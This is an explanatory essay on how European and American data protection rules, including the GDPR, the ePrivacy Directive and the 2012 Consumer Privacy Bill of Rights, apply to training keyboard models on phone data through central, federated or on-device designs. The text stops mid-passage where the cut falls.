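# Data protection rules for training on personal data held on devices

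## Training on devices and the two sets of rules

Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about people, including what they may collect and how long they may keep it. These limits matter to companies that build machine learning models because many of the most useful training examples are on people's phones. In Europe the limits come mainly from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which is binding law. The American counterpart is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the Obama administration put forward in *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012). The administration proposed the principles to Congress, which never enacted them.

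### Why companies want the data on phones

A machine learning model is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running the program on examples and adjusting the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs come closer to the right answers. For a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, an example is a few words of text and the word that followed them. The model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability, and training raises the probability of the word the person typed.

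A company could train such a model on text from the web, but McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, expected chat and text messages to differ a good deal from Wikipedia, and the photos on a phone to differ from typical photos on Flickr. Phone data also come with labels, whereas most training needs somebody to label the examples. In typed text, the next word is the label, and photos acquire labels when their owner deletes, shares or looks at them again. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Optimization*, also suggested using phone data to predict which notifications matter most to the user.

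The same data are also extremely private. What a person types on a phone includes passwords, web addresses and messages to other people, who have no say in which keyboard the sender uses.

### One keyboard, three designs

An engineer can build the next-word keyboard in three ways, which differ in what leaves the phone.

Design A uses central training, the traditional method. The keyboard uploads all typed text to the company's data centre, where the company shuffles the examples, spreads them evenly over its machines and trains the model. The company then holds a store of text that it can inspect, train other models on, or put to a different use.

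Design B uses federated learning, which keeps the text on the phone. Each phone receives a copy of the shared model, trains it on the local text and sends back only a model update, which is the numerical change to the parameters. An update has one number per parameter, so its size does not grow with the amount of text on the phone. The company combines the updates from many phones to improve the shared model, then sends it out again. Konečný and colleagues saw no reason for the server to store an update after applying it, since the update is meant to improve one particular model.

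Design C uses local personalisation. The company ships a finished model with the keyboard, and the phone adapts its copy to the owner's habits without sending anything out. The keyboard can learn the name of the owner's street but not a new slang word from other people's messages, and the company learns nothing that would improve the next version.

### How federated averaging works

Design B needs a procedure for turning many separate pieces of training into one model. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, which proceeds in rounds:

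1. The server chooses a random group of phones and sends each one the current model.
2. Each phone splits its own examples into small batches. For every batch it calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the model's error, and moves the parameter a small step that way.
3. After one or more passes through its examples, the phone returns its altered parameters.
4. The server averages the returned parameters, weighting each phone by its number of examples. The average is the new shared model, and the next round begins.

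Suppose that two phones take part, one with 100 examples and one with 300. For a single parameter, the first phone returns 0.8 and the second returns 0.4. The server computes (100 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.5. A plain average would be 0.6, but the second phone's value counts three times as much because that phone has three times as much data.

The result is the same whether the phones send new values or changes. If the parameter was 0.6 at the start of the round, the changes are +0.2 and −0.2. Their weighted average is −0.1, and 0.6 − 0.1 is again 0.5.

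The weights follow from the goal. The company wants parameters *w* that make the average error over all *n* examples as small as possible, just as in central training. If phone *k* holds *n*ₖ of the examples and has an average error of *F*ₖ(*w*) on them, then the overall average error is

*f*(*w*) = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *F*ₖ(*w*).

So designs A and B have the same target. They differ in how closely the procedure can approach it, because each phone takes many steps using only its own data before the server averages anything.

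Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues demonstrated this with two models for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, their average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging therefore sends every phone the same model at the start of a round.

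Phones do so much of the work themselves because communication is limited. The team assumed that a phone would take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and that it could upload at no more than about one megabyte per second. Extra computation on the phone adds little burden by comparison. The team therefore measured its method by the number of rounds it needed, and compared it with a simpler one in which each phone takes a single step per round.

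The largest experiment in "Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" trained a model to predict the next word. The researchers grouped 10 million public posts from a social network by author to simulate more than 500,000 phones, each holding at most 5,000 words. Each training round used 200 of these phones. The model had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and just under five million parameters, and the researchers tested it on posts by other authors. Federated averaging needed 35 rounds before the model's first guess was right 10.5% of the time, while the simpler method, federated SGD, needed 820.

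This is good evidence that federated training of a keyboard model is practical, but the test used public posts on the researchers' own machines, not private messages on real phones. It also compared only federated methods, so it did not measure how much less accurate design B is than design A. A smaller experiment on image recognition did compare central with federated training. Ordinary central training reached 86% accuracy after 197,500 steps, and federated averaging reached 85% after 2,000 rounds.

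The gain also depends on how much the phones' data differ from one another. For handwritten digits shuffled evenly among the simulated phones, the best setting cut the number of rounds from 626 to 18. When most phones held only two of the ten digits, the best setting cut it from 483 to 173, and a poor setting raised it to 1,000. Real users' data also differ, though perhaps less sharply. With lines from Shakespeare divided by speaking role, which the researchers thought closer to real use, the number of rounds fell from 3,906 to 41.

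McMahan and colleagues also presented the method as a privacy measure that directly applies the "focused collection" principle in the 2012 White House report. Whether sending updates meets such a legal standard depends on what the standard requires and what an update can reveal about the text it was computed from.

### The vocabulary of the GDPR

Duties under European data protection law depend on a few defined terms. The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". A natural person is a human being, not a company, and the GDPR calls the person whom the data concern the data subject. Someone is identifiable if others can single them out directly or indirectly, even without a name, for instance through a location or an online identifier. The sentence "I'm at the clinic until four", stored next to a device number, is personal data if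 the number can be traced to the phone's owner.

Processing covers any operation on personal data, such as collecting, storing, consulting, altering or erasing it. Training a model on a person's messages is processing, and so is deleting the messages afterwards.

The controller is the person or body that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how the processing happens. In design A, this is the keyboard company. If the company rents servers from a cloud provider that only follows its instructions, the provider is a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company with no office in the EU still falls under the GDPR when it processes the data of people in the EU to offer them a product, even a free one.

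Processing is lawful only if at least one of six grounds, called legal bases, applies. The first is the data subject's consent. The next four cover processing that is necessary for a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, protecting someone's life or similarly vital interests, or a public task. The last is legitimate interests, which applies if the processing is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party and the data subject's interests and rights do not override that interest. A company that wants text for training a keyboard will usually choose between consent and legitimate interests.

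A legal basis is only the entry condition. The controller must also follow the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal basis, treat people fairly and be open with them about the processing.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for stated purposes and do not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: use data that are adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
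- Accuracy: keep data correct, and promptly fix or erase those that are wrong.
- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs.
- Integrity and confidentiality: protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
- Accountability: take responsibility for all of the above and be able to demonstrate compliance.

These principles still apply after a person consents to the use of their data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), an introduction for lawyers first published in 2019, stresses that many of the GDPR's rules continue to bind a company that has consent. For example, a keyboard user who ticks a consent box has not given the company permission to keep every message forever.

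The other rules depend on the definition of personal data, which has lately been in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments under which data that could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the 2016 definition still applied.

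### A common origin in 1973

The European and American principles share an origin in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report from the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The department's Secretary had set up a committee on computer records about people in 1972, with members from law, computing, social services and state politics. The committee concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. It recommended a federal Code of Fair Information Practice, based on five principles and backed by criminal penalties and civil remedies.

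No record-keeping system may be secret. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it. They must be able to correct errors in the record and stop the organisation from using their information for a new purpose without their consent. An organisation that holds these records must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

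The third principle is an early form of purpose limitation, but none of the five caps how much data an organisation may collect. Data minimisation and focused collection, the two rules that apply most directly to a keyboard that uploads everything, go beyond the 1973 list.

The White House claimed in 2012 that the United States had "pioneered" these principles. The claim is partly fair, but the committee also reviewed reports from Canada, Great Britain and Sweden, and its preface names two 1972 studies, one Canadian and one Swedish, as sharing its concerns.

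Hoofnagle and colleagues trace the split between the United States and Europe over the principles to the 1970s. Congress applied them seriously to the federal government, through the Privacy Act of 1974, but in the private sector only to credit reporting. European countries expanded them and applied them to both government and business. By 1990 the European Commission feared that differing national laws would hamper trade within the common market, and its proposal led to the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The GDPR, a single regulation that has applied since 25 May 2018, replaced the Directive but kept much of its content. The largest practical change was in enforcement. In 2017 the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could impose, whereas fines under the GDPR can reach eight figures or more.

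The 2012 proposal aimed to close the gap in US privacy law. Most federal statutes covered particular sectors, such as health care and finance, or children's data online, leaving out much of the personal data on the internet. The White House restated the 1973 principles as seven consumer rights, including respect for context and focused collection, and asked Congress to write them into law. In the meantime, it hoped companies would sign up to codes of conduct. Joining was voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could hold a company to a code it had publicly adopted.

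Congress did not act on the request. In June 2026 a House subcommittee was still arguing over a different bill, the SECURE Data Act, which would create the first nationwide consumer privacy framework, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Supporters of the bill counted 22 states with their own privacy laws. A company that launches design A in France needs a legal basis before the first message reaches its servers, and must be able to show a regulator that it follows the Article 5 principles. If it launches the same keyboard in the United States, the 2012 principles do not themselves bind it. Its duties there depend on its own public promises, any sectoral statute that applies, and the state where the user lives.

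## The 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights never became law, but it is directly relevant to how companies train models with data from phones. The administration illustrated its principles with examples, and three of them, about a mobile game, a search engine and a social network, resemble the case of a phone keyboard.

President Obama presented the report on 23 February 2012. It grew out of a discussion paper that the Department of Commerce published in December 2010, which drew more than 100 written comments. The principles cover commercial uses of personal data, which the White House defined as any data "linkable to a specific individual". This can include data linked to a device, such as a smartphone identifier that a company uses to build a profile of the owner's habits. Typed text that arrives on a server with a device number attached would almost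 certainly count as personal data.

The seven rights are:

- Individual control: consumers can control what data companies collect and how they use them, and can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.
- Transparency: companies explain clearly what they collect, why they need it and when they will delete it.
- Respect for context: companies collect, use and disclose data in ways that fit the context in which consumers provided them.
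- Security: companies keep data safe and handle them responsibly.
- Access and accuracy: consumers can see and correct data about themselves.
- Focused collection: companies observe reasonable limits on what they collect and keep.
- Accountability: companies answer to enforcement authorities and consumers for following the other six, and bind anyone who receives the data from them.

The White House wanted companies to apply the seven principles more strictly in some contexts than in others. The choices that a company offers, for example, should match the amount, range and sensitivity of the data. A company that only calculates statistics about how people use its service might not need to let them refuse, while one that holds long histories of a person's internet use might need to offer simple, prominent and detailed choices. A company whose keyboard uploads everything its owner types is much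 closer to the second case.

### Codes of conduct and a request to Congress

General principles leave many practical questions open for a keyboard company, such as whether it may upload text from a password field. The White House wanted codes of conduct to cover these. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, would bring together companies, privacy advocates, state attorneys general and academics to agree on a code for a particular market, but the government would not write the code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would treat a breach of an adopted code as deception of consumers, as it does a broken privacy policy. A company that followed its code could expect the FTC to count that in its favour in an investigation.

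The administration asked Congress for a law that would let the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the seven rights directly. The FTC would review codes of conduct, and companies that followed an approved code would be safe from enforcement of the statute itself. The law would override inconsistent state laws. The White House advised Congress not to prescribe particular technologies or rule out business models that used data in unforeseen ways.

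Progress on the codes was slow. By February 2014 companies were testing privacy guidelines for mobile apps, but some participants had not signed on, according to Next TV's *Groups Want White House To Put 'Bill' in Privacy Bill of Rights*. That month a coalition that included the civil rights organisation NAACP and the consumer group Consumers Union asked the administration for legislation.

### Respect for context

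Respect for context combines two older principles. Purpose specification requires a company to state its purposes when it collects data, and use limitation requires it to keep to them. Under those two rules alone, a company sets its own limits. A keyboard maker, for example, could list twenty purposes in its privacy policy and use the data for all of them.

The White House added a standard that does not depend on the purposes a company lists. Under it, uses should fit both the company's relationship with the consumer and the context in which the consumer disclosed the data. The White House also accepted that the relationship may change after collection, and that new uses can benefit consumers. The principle is therefore stricter than the older rules about purposes that a company mentions only deep in a long notice, and looser about purposes it thinks of later. The GDPR deals with later purposes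 through a separate compatibility test.

To work out the context, a company should consider what its customers are likely to understand about its use of data. The evidence includes its products, its explanations, research on consumers' attitudes and customer feedback. The company should also consider customers' age, because children and teenagers may need more protection than adults.

Some uses of personal data are so ordinary that a company may infer consent. An online shop can give a customer's address to a delivery firm without a prominent notice, because customers know that delivery requires it. The White House also let companies infer consent for most marketing to their own customers, preventing fraud, meeting legal obligations, protecting intellectual property, and analysing how consumers use a service in order to improve it. The last of these matters most for training, but a company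 may infer consent only if it also follows the other principles.

Uses outside the original context call for "heightened" transparency and choice. If a company plans such a use when it collects the data, it should disclose the plan prominently then, in a way that consumers can easily act on. If it decides on the use later, it must take heightened measures before reusing the data, and these may have to be stricter than those that would have been enough at collection.

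The game saves a player's progress by recording the unique identifier of the player's phone. That may fit the context, particularly if the company uses the identifier for nothing else. If the company also passes the identifier to other firms for targeted advertising, it should tell players and let them prevent the disclosure. The White House did not say that the company must wait for players to agree, so an opt-out would apparently suffice.

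The social network is a harder case because its users share so much, including updates, photos and videos that the company has to process to run the service. The White House placed further uses of this data on a continuum. The company does not need to ask users each time it uses existing data to improve the service, because they expect it to do so. It may even create a new service from the data without asking, provided the new use is consistent with what people have come to expect of a social network. Leasing profiles to data brokers is much further from those expectations, so the company would have to disclose the practice prominently and explicitly, and give users a meaningful chance to stop it.

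### Focused collection

Under the principle of focused collection, companies should collect "only as much personal data as they need" for the purposes that the principle of respect for context allows. Once they no longer need the data, they should securely dispose of it or de-identify it by breaking its link to the person, unless the law requires them to keep it.

Even if saving a player's progress is a proper purpose, the game company should consider whether it needs the phone's own identifier or whether one that can be linked to fewer other records would do. Other apps may read the same phone identifier, so anyone who obtains records from several apps can match them. A number that the game generated for its own use would not allow this matching.

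Focused collection can still involve collecting a lot of data. Search engines, for example, log people's queries, which include personal data, to improve their results. The White House accepted this as long as the purposes are clear and the company keeps the data no longer than those purposes require. It set no maximum amount of data or fixed retention period.

### The principles applied to the three keyboards

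Inferred consent is a weak basis for design A, which uploads all typed text for central training. The search engine case gives design A some support, since both companies record what people type and use it to improve the product. But a search engine must receive a query to answer it, and a social network must receive a photo to show it, so the question in those cases is what else the company may do with data it already has. A keyboard can suggest words using a model stored on the phone. The company in design A collects the text, including passwords and private messages, only to train on it. A company following the principles should at least ask clearly when the owner sets up the keyboard.

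Design A is harder to justify under the focused collection principle. The company needs short runs of ordinary words to train a next-word model, but not passwords, account names or a record of which phone sent which sentence. In 2012 a company could reasonably have argued that it had no practical way to train a shared model without uploading people's text. That argument became weaker once federated learning was available, though its strength still depends on how much accuracy the company would lose by switching.

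Design B follows focused collection much more closely. No text reaches the server, and discarding each model update after averaging matches the instruction to dispose of data once it is no longer needed. The principle remains relevant, though, because an update may still be personal data if it arrives with a device identifier and someone could infer text from it.

The claim by McMahan and colleagues that federated learning applies focused collection is therefore fair, but it covers only one of the two principles. Respect for context governs how a company uses data as well as what it collects, so moving the training onto the phone does not make a purpose fit the context. Suppose the company used design B to train a model on private messages to predict which advertisements a person will click. Little data would leave the phone, but the company would be using the messages for something their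 writers did not expect.

Design C raises few questions under either principle, because the company collects nothing and the phone uses its owner's words to help them type.

### Improving the service or using the data for something new

Training a keyboard's next-word model on typed text is a fairly clear case of improving a service. The owner sees the result where they typed the text, and better suggestions serve the keyboard's purpose. Whether training counts as improving the service becomes less clear as the model does more.

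Suppose the company next trains a model to draft whole replies inside the keyboard. This is a new feature, but the social network example allows even a new service if it matches what users expect. The company could reasonably argue that people who accept suggested words will not be surprised by suggested sentences.

A company might instead train a general-purpose model on the typed messages to answer questions, write software and summarise contracts, then sell access to other businesses. The messages would then serve customers who have never used the keyboard, for tasks unrelated to typing. The White House tied improvement to the service the consumer was using and to what people expect of it. On that reading, the training is a new use even if the company describes it as improving its services, and the company should disclose it prominently and offer a real choice. If it had already collected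 the messages for the keyboard, it would need to do both before reusing them.

This result has a serious weakness because expectations change. If most companies train general-purpose models on their customers' data and most people know it, the practice could become part of the context. Kerry, who had led the task force that developed the 2012 principles, warned about this problem in privacy law generally. In *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today* (2018), he argued that privacy needs a more constant anchor than shifting expectations.

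The focused collection principle does little to limit the data a company collects for a general-purpose model. A company can say roughly what data a next-word model needs, and a critic can check the claim. But a general-purpose model can learn something from almost any text, so limiting collection to what the company needs excludes very little. The time limit is similarly weak if the company always has another model to train. Almost all of the restraint has to come from the respect for context principle, which determines whether training a general-purpose model is an acceptable purpose in the first place.

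### The 2015 discussion draft

The White House had acknowledged that a statute would need to state companies' duties more specifically than its report did. On 27 February 2015 it released a discussion draft that attempted this, the *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015).

The draft defined context as the circumstances surrounding a company's processing of personal data and listed eleven factors. They include the history of the company's dealings with the person, the age and sophistication of its users, and what reasonable users would understand about its processing, "including through any notice provided" by the company. Another factor is the type of data a company would foreseeably process to "improve or market" a product the person had requested.

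If the processing was reasonable in light of context, the section on respect for context did not apply at all. If it was not, the company had to analyse the privacy risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, including heightened transparency and control. There was an exception for data analysis under a Privacy Review Board, a supervisory panel approved by the FTC. The board could excuse the company from giving notice and choice if it found that:

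- giving them was impractical;
- the analysis was likely to bring substantial benefits, and not only to the company;
- the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risks;
- the likely benefits outweighed the remaining risks.

The draft changed focused collection more than it changed respect for context. The 2012 version limited companies to collecting the data they needed. Under the draft, a company could collect, keep and use data "in a manner that is reasonable in light of context", and had to consider ways to minimise privacy risk. It also had to delete or de-identify the data within a reasonable time after fulfilling the purposes for which it "first collected" them. A company was exempt from both limits if it offered heightened transparency and control, or worked under a review board.

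These changes would have made design A of the keyboard considerably easier to defend. Uploading text to improve suggestions matches one of the eleven factors, and a sentence in the privacy notice would help show that reasonable users understood the practice. The company would no longer have to show that it needed the uploads. Training a general-purpose model would probably still fall outside the context, but a review board might have approved it without notice on the grounds that the public would benefit. The draft probably would not have covered design C at all, because it applied only to data under a company's control.

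The draft also barred the FTC from requiring any specific product or technology when it enforced the act. The agency could have accused a company of collecting text unreasonably, but it could not have ordered the company to adopt federated learning.

The FTC could seek penalties of up to $35,000 for each day of violation or, after giving notice, up to $5,000 for each consumer directly affected. A company could avoid the per-consumer calculation by filing a sworn objection within 45 days. The total could not exceed $25 million, or $25 per user for a keyboard with a million users. State attorneys general could usually obtain only court orders, and individuals could not sue under the act.

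### Opposition from every side

Consumer groups objected to the draft within days. In a letter to the president, the Center for Digital Democracy (2015) and 13 other signatories, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Consumer Watchdog, wrote that it fell short of the promise of 2012. They said it would override strong state laws, its fines would not deter large companies, and its review boards could approve unreasonable uses of data. They also complained that most of their organisations had seen the text only a week before its release. Consumers Union (2015) disliked the emphasis on harm, since people would gain control over their data only where there was a risk, not simply because they wanted privacy.

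Many businesses objected for nearly the opposite reason. Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Electronics Association, a trade group, thought that broad definitions and steep penalties would create uncertainty for companies and slow the development of connected devices, according to Next TV's *Privacy Bill Followers Don't Keep Their Feelings Private*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the proposal a step backwards that borrowed from Europe. Microsoft, however, welcomed the draft as the start of a conversation.

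Officials at the FTC, which would have had to enforce the act, did not support it either. Jessica Rich, who ran its consumer protection bureau, called the requirements "fuzzy" and hard to enforce, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Live from IAPP Global Privacy Summit in D.C* (2015). She said the long definition of context in particular made it hard to decide when a company must offer consumers a choice. Another complaint was that a company could change its privacy policy without asking people to opt in again. This would have mattered for a keyboard that began with next-word prediction and later moved to a larger model. The draft required advance notice of a material change and some compensating control over data already collected, but that control did not have to be express consent.

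### Who decides what the context is

The most important criticism of the draft, made by the Center for Digital Democracy and its fellow signatories, was that some of the rules would apply only if a company itself determined that its processing was inconsistent with context. The draft did set an objective standard, and the FTC could have disagreed with the company. But the company would have decided first, and the section on context did not require it to record a decision that its processing was reasonable, or to tell anyone. A keyboard company that wrongly considered its uploads reasonable would have continued them.

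In 2012 the White House defended flexible privacy standards by comparing them with older laws. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade" without listing them, the Copyright Act defines copies by reference to technologies "now known or later developed", and the FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Agency guidelines, court decisions and industry practice gradually gave these terms a more definite meaning. The administration expected codes of conduct to provide most of the detail for privacy. It also argued that flexibility would let companies concentrate on the privacy issues that mattered most to their customers.

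Federated learning supports this defence. Google's researchers published the method years after the report, and the principle of focused collection applied to it without amendment. A statute that prescribed the technology of 2012 could easily have failed to cover it, or even hindered its use.

But the comparison with the Sherman Act works only if somebody outside the company regularly decides cases. The 2015 draft made that less likely. It ruled out private lawsuits and delayed any action for two years after enactment. The FTC could make rules about review boards and codes, but had no general power to define "context". A company that followed an approved code had a complete defence, and the draft presumed that codes from the Department of Commerce's process were good enough. The consumer groups thought industry dominated that process. Under the draft, companies would have had a large part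 in deciding what its flexible terms came to mean.

### How the draft lapsed

The draft had no obvious supporters in Congress. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, opposed it as too weak and introduced a separate bill, while the majority party showed no interest. As of March 2015, nobody had formally introduced the draft, and according to Ad Law Access' *Obama Administration Receives Little Support for the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights* (2015), it was unlikely to reach either chamber without substantial changes.

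A year later, Singer reported in *Federal Efforts In Data Privacy Move Slowly* that the White House effort had given consumers few new controls over their data. Kerry wrote in 2018 that the draft "did not get much traction" and called the initiative unfinished business. By then California had passed its own privacy act, the kind of state law the draft would have overridden.

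## Whether European law applies when data stay on the phone

The American draft of 2015 applied only to data under a company's control, so it probably did not cover design C. European law has no such single test. If a keyboard company promises that typed text never leaves the phone, its duties depend on whether anyone processes personal data, whether the company is the controller for that processing, and whether the company has stored information on the phone or read information from it. The GDPR covers the first two questions. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 covers the third, and it also protects information that is not personal data.

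The GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive have different tests, so one can apply to a product when the other does not. A company that reads how much free memory a phone has, and records no identifier, learns nothing about an identifiable person, so the GDPR may not apply. But it has still read information from the phone, so the ePrivacy Directive may require the owner's consent.

### Processing without uploading

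The GDPR's definition of processing does not depend on where the operation happens or whether the data move. A phone that adapts a next-word model to its owner's messages reads the messages and computes with them, so personal data are processed in design C as well as in design A.

The GDPR does not apply to processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). Recital 18, part of the explanatory preamble, describes such activities as having no connection to professional or commercial activity, and gives letter-writing and keeping addresses as examples. Someone who types a friend's address or mentions a colleague's illness in a personal message therefore does not have to comply with the GDPR.

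The Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest authority on EU law, reads the household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003) it refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her fellow parish workers on a web page, because anyone on the internet could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014) it refused the exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath. The exemption is much more likely to cover what someone types privately on a phone.

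The household exemption covers only natural persons, so a company cannot claim it. Under Recital 18, the GDPR does apply to controllers and processors that "provide the means for processing personal data for such personal or household activities". A keyboard company is therefore not exempt merely because its customers use the product at home. The recital does not settle whether a company that provides the means is a controller.

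### Is the maker of design C a controller?

The keyboard company is clearly the controller in design A, but it is harder to say whether it is the controller in design C. The company wrote the code that reads the owner's messages, but the code runs on the owner's phone for the owner's benefit, and the company never sees the result.

On one view the company only makes a tool and is not a controller. A spreadsheet publisher also writes code that processes personal data on other people's computers, and nobody considers it the controller of the data in a family's budget. Recital 78 of the GDPR supports this view. It says producers of applications "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account in their designs, which would be strange wording if writing the code already gave them binding duties. Some of a controller's duties would also be pointless here. For example, a controller must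 give people a copy of their data on request, but the maker of design C has no data to copy.

On the other view, the company is a controller because it decides which words the phone learns from, whether to skip password fields and how long the learned parameters last. It can change any of these by releasing a new version of the keyboard, while the phone's owner may decide only whether to use it.

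The Court has also held that a controller need not see the data. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, it found the religious community jointly responsible for notes that members took while preaching from door to door, whether or not the community could read them. In 2023 it ruled that a Lithuanian public health body that had commissioned a Covid-19 app from a software company could be a controller without processing any data itself, provided it had taken part in deciding the purposes and means of the processing.

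These rulings do not settle the question because their facts differ from those of Design C, which uses a person's own words, on that person's phone, to help them type. The notes described the people who answered the door, and the app collected information about its users for somebody else.

Regulators have taken a middle position. In a 2013 opinion on smartphone apps, the EU's national data protection authorities wrote that a developer's responsibility would be "considerably limited" if no personal data were available outside the device. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the authorities' joint working party, recommended in 2021 that carmakers process data inside the vehicle where possible. It also repeated the warning in recital 18 of the GDPR, but only for carmakers that act as controllers or processors.

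Whether the company is merely a toolmaker is probably best judged by how much the owner decides. If a keyboard offers personalisation as a setting, explains it and lets the owner erase what it has learned, the owner makes the important choices. If the keyboard learns from everything by default and cannot be reset, the company has made those choices, and the argument that it only makes a tool is less convincing.

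Whether the GDPR applies makes little practical difference for most of its rules, because design C can comply easily with a short notice, sensible defaults and a reset button. It matters more for sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. If the company is a controller, it might need explicit consent before the phone trains on messages about its owner's chemotherapy.

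Design B is a much clearer case. The company is very likely the controller for both the training on the phone and the averaging on the server, because it chooses the phones, sends them the model, sets the number of passes through the text and receives the results, all to improve its own product. As controller, it would need a legal basis for using the text on the phone, even if it never received anything that identified the owner.

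Official praise for federated learning can be misleading when the data are on phones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote in a briefing (European Union, 2025) that federated learning keeps personal data under the controller's control. This is accurate for hospitals that train a model together, since each hospital is already the controller of its patients' records. On a phone, the owner holds the data and is normally exempt from data protection law.

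The briefing also describes a version with no central server, in which devices send their parameters directly to one another. A keyboard company using it would receive nothing. But its code would send one owner's update to other people's phones for a purpose the company chose, so on the Court's reasoning the company would probably still be a controller.

### Consent to store or read information on a phone

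The ePrivacy Directive treats a person's device and its contents as part of their private sphere. Article 5(3) prohibits storing information in a user's "terminal equipment", which includes phones and computers, or accessing information already stored there, unless the user has consented after receiving clear and comprehensive information.

Storing or accessing data on a device does not require consent if the sole purpose is to transmit a communication over a network, or if it is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. For example, a webmail site does not need consent to store a code that keeps a user logged in.

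Each member state applies the article through its own law. The German version is section 25 of the TDDDG (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). In *Planet49* (2019), a case about an online lottery in Germany, the Court of Justice held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, and that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

Most people know the article as the cookie rule, but regulators apply it much more widely. The EDPB's Guidelines 2/2023, finalised in October 2024, address how it applies to newer techniques (EDPB, 2024). For the article to apply under the first version of the guidelines, an operation must concern information, involve terminal equipment, take place in the context of publicly available communications services, and amount to storage or access (*EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Tracking Technologies Under the ePrivacy Directive*, 2023).

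*New Draft Guidelines on Tracking Techniques under ePrivacy Directive* (2023) explains that, under the guidelines, processing on the device can fall under Article 5(3) when selected parties can obtain the results through an interface on the device. In the board's view, if the code sends a result back to a server, whoever supplied the code has gained access to information on the device, even if the device produced that information itself.

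Design B appears to meet all four conditions. The update is information, the phone is terminal equipment on a public network, and the company's code instructs the phone to send the update to the company. Design A needs consent too, because uploading text is also access. Switching to federated learning therefore does not remove the need for consent.

One objection is that an update is not "already stored" on the phone, since it does not exist until the company's code computes it. The EDPB answers that storage can be brief and can include the phone's working memory, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warned that the board's very wide reading of storage, information and access might have unintended consequences. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce data protection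 law, so a company that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

The keyboard works with the model it already has, which would weaken an argument by the company that the updates are strictly necessary because good suggestions are part of the service. Federated averaging also uses only a small fraction of phones in each round. No owner's suggestions depend on that owner's own update, so the keyboard would work just as well for someone who refused to send one.

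The company is in a much stronger position with Design C. Installing the keyboard stores a program and a model on the phone, but the owner asked for the keyboard. If the owner has also turned on personalisation, storing the adapted parameters is necessary to provide it. No result leaves the phone, so the passage on local processing does not apply. The company's position would be weaker if it stored a profile of the owner's habits that was not needed for the suggestions.

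Consent under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers only access to data on the phone. Later processing of personal data still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and one well-drafted consent request can often cover both the access and the processing.

### When a model update is personal data

Article 5(3) applies to design B whatever the update contains. The GDPR applies to the company's handling of the update only if the update is personal data, which means it must relate to a person and there must be some way to identify that person.

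The link between a model update and the user is fairly easy to establish. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate's exam answers, the Court held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. A single number in an update, such as a change of −0.2 to one parameter, means little alone, but a full update can contain millions of such numbers, all calculated from one user's words. Attackers can sometimes recover parts of the text from them. The EDPS briefing therefore warns against assuming that the exchanged data are anonymous.

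Whether an update identifies someone depends on who holds it. If it arrives with an account name or a device number, the company can trace it to the device's owner, and it is personal data. Replacing the name with a code does not necessarily change this. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation if the data can be attributed to a person only with additional information, which the controller keeps separately and protects. In *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P), decided on 4 September 2025, the Court examined what happens when the coded data go to an organisation that lacks this information.

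The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. It invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. They first registered with proof of identity, then submitted comments, and the SRB gave each comment a random code. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not see the registration database. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

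The EDPS upheld the complaints, and the SRB went to court. The EU's General Court sided with the SRB in 2023, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. Three of its findings matter for a model update:

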